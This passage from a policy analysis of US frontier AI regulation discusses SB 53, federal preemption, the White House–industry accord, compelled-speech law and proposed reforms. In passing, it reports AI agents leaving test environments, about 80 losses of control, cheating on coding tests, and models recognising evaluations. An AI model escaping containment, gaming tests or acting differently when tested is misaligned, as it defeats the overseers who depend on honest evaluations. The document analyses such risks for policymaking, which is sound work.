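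How much of an obstacle the rules would create depends on whom they cover. If they applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53's main duties do, most start-ups would be exempt, and the burden would fall on Anthropic, Google, Meta and others that can afford it. The suspicion becomes more plausible if California also adopts the spending test that AVERI supports, because that would bring in start-ups with large research budgets and few customers. Safety is a reason to include them, since a developer's lack of revenue doesn't make its model less dangerous. Legislators could ease the burden by letting smaller developers share monitoring tools or by phasing in the requirements.

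Lawmakers can judge a company's proposal better by whether it would also constrain that company than by the company's motives, which are a poor guide. A monitoring duty would have constrained OpenAI in July, perhaps more than anyone else.

OpenAI has since asked for similar rules more broadly. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers, the services that run models, and the organisations that deploy them to secure the systems they control. The company wants consensus safeguards now and stronger rules as models become more capable.

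### Can Washington overrule the states?

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. The Trump administration has tried to get much of the same effect without legislation. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The order also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. But a president can't repeal a state statute by order, an agency can override one only with authority from Congress, and the task force still has to win its cases in court.

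ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order, and Illinois enacted its frontier law in July. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks.

The administration's best-known target was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". A federal proposal in July singled it out, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, although Colorado had already repealed it. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* also treats Colorado as the test case in the courts. We can infer fairly little from a dispute over biased decisions about how a judge would treat a law on catastrophic risk.

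Bills in Congress are a more serious threat to SB 53. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would very probably cover SB 53. It might not cover California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on general laws about business practices and public nuisance. The White House and Congress were also discussing trading preemption for child-safety legislation that month, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026), but they had not agreed on a text.

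OpenAI's plan, published that June, combined the two approaches. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI wanted Congress to copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states. That makes its August request to California less surprising, because a stricter SB 53 could become the model for a single national rule, which a company operating everywhere would probably prefer to several state ones. But Congress might copy today's weak definitions and then stop the states from fixing them.

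The federal government, meanwhile, has made its own arrangements, mostly without legislation. A June 2026 order on advanced AI called for a voluntary framework, and by July officials were negotiating standards for releasing new models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the framework gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. No state law allows such a drastic step. But states publish their rules, whereas a company dealing with the federal government may not know in advance what will get its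 model withdrawn.

On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed a further accord, in which the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

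In December the companies added dates. By the end of 2026 they are to hire an auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies also still write the standards, which is the main weakness of the state laws, and the accord has no penalty for breaking a promise. A real advantage of the accord is that its auditors could start a year before Illinois requires any.

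Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. A bill that only blocks state AI laws now looks unlikely to pass, and Trump could veto a strict federal law. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). But unless Trump and the new Congress compromise, the states will probably remain free to act in 2027.

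### Can a state make a company describe its risks?

The First Amendment protects companies against some laws that force them to speak. Courts are fairly lenient when a state requires a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells, such as a food's ingredients. They are much stricter when a law requires a company to express an opinion on a contested subject.

The leading California precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which the federal appeals court covering the state decided in September 2024. A state law required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that the reports required companies to take positions on controversial political questions, not just disclose commercial facts. It therefore applied its strictest test and concluded that the reporting rules were probably unconstitutional.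 California later agreed not to enforce them.

Like the social media law, SB 53 requires companies to describe their own policies, including how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that the size of such risks is a matter of opinion. The state could answer that a framework concerns the safety of a product, whereas the social media reports concerned which views a company would allow on its platform. The state's argument seems stronger, but a challenger could cite *X Corp.* In December 2025, xAI sued over another California law, AB 2013, arguing that requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data compelled speech. That month's executive order also told the Commerce Department to look for state disclosure rules that might violate the First Amendment.

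Requiring a company to explain its views on risk raises a free-speech problem that rules about conduct mostly avoid, which is awkward for those who prefer disclosure because it seems modest. A company required to monitor agents or encrypt model weights can still say what it likes about those measures. Companies might argue that limits on releasing a model also restrict speech, but that argument would be harder to make against a requirement to lock a server room.

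Within a disclosure law, requiring specific facts is also legally safer than requiring general explanations. A test score, an incident date or an outside evaluator's name looks much more like an ingredient list than an essay on acceptable risk does. A more precise SB 53 might therefore be easier to defend in court.

### Reforms that would keep the disclosure model

Legislators could fix several weaknesses without deciding how safe a model has to be.

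**Measurable thresholds.** Most frameworks rely on phrases such as "meaningful" help to novices, so outsiders can't tell when a model has crossed a threshold. A law could require companies to name a test for each capability threshold and the result that triggers safeguards, while letting them choose both. A company might pick a result its models will never reach, but its choice would be public and open to criticism. A model may also have learned to recognise the test, so a low score should never count as proof of safety. Companies could give the state their exact criteria for biological weapons in confidence, much as Anthropic already shares its own with selected organisations.

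**Standard formats.** Comparing two developers' risk assessments means reading two long documents that may not report the same things. New York's new office could probably fix this by rule, without a new statute, by asking every large developer to report the same few figures on a standard form, perhaps including the share of important changes that a human reviews and the number of times an agent left its test environment. The direct cost would be small. The larger risk is that companies would focus on what the form covers and neglect everything else, so the office would have to revise it regularly.

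SB 53 lets a company publish its justification up to 30 days after a material change. In February, OpenAI avoided the question of whether it had to publish one by calling its planned rewording a clarification. Legislators could require companies to give notice and reasons before weakening a safeguard, along with a marked-up copy of the old text. They could also treat clarifications as changes if they reduce what the company must do. This would delay some reasonable revisions by a few weeks, but changes that strengthen a safeguard could take effect at once.

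**Near-miss reporting.** California's definition of a reportable incident mostly covers events in which someone has already been hurt. A better definition would include any case in which an agent leaves its test environment or enters an outside system without permission, and any theft of a frontier model's weights. An agency could handle reports of the 80 or so losses of control that California says OpenAI described to investigators, as long as developers did not have to report routine cheating on coding tests. The agency would need secure storage and several technically trained staff.

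The more troubling drawback is that a company could file fewer reports by looking less hard for things to report. That is a good reason to adopt OpenAI's proposal for mandatory monitoring at the same time, even though it goes beyond disclosure.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by companies or by assessors they select. This is slightly overstated, since government institutes have tested some models, but most outside access does depend on the company's invitation. The federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and handle their funding, so that their next contract would depend less on a favourable report. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise calls for verifiable evidence in federal policy.

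Leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body would have the expertise that states lack, but the largest developers would strongly influence its tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers many other proposals, from state bills to executive actions.

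Money is unlikely to be the main difficulty with audits. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, which would be less than 0.1% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with SB 53's full duties. Qualified evaluators are much scarcer. The state could charge developers a fee, as New York does to fund its office, and assign the evaluators itself. But if it introduced audits without requiring measurable thresholds, it would be paying scarce experts to confirm that companies had done what the companies themselves considered appropriate.
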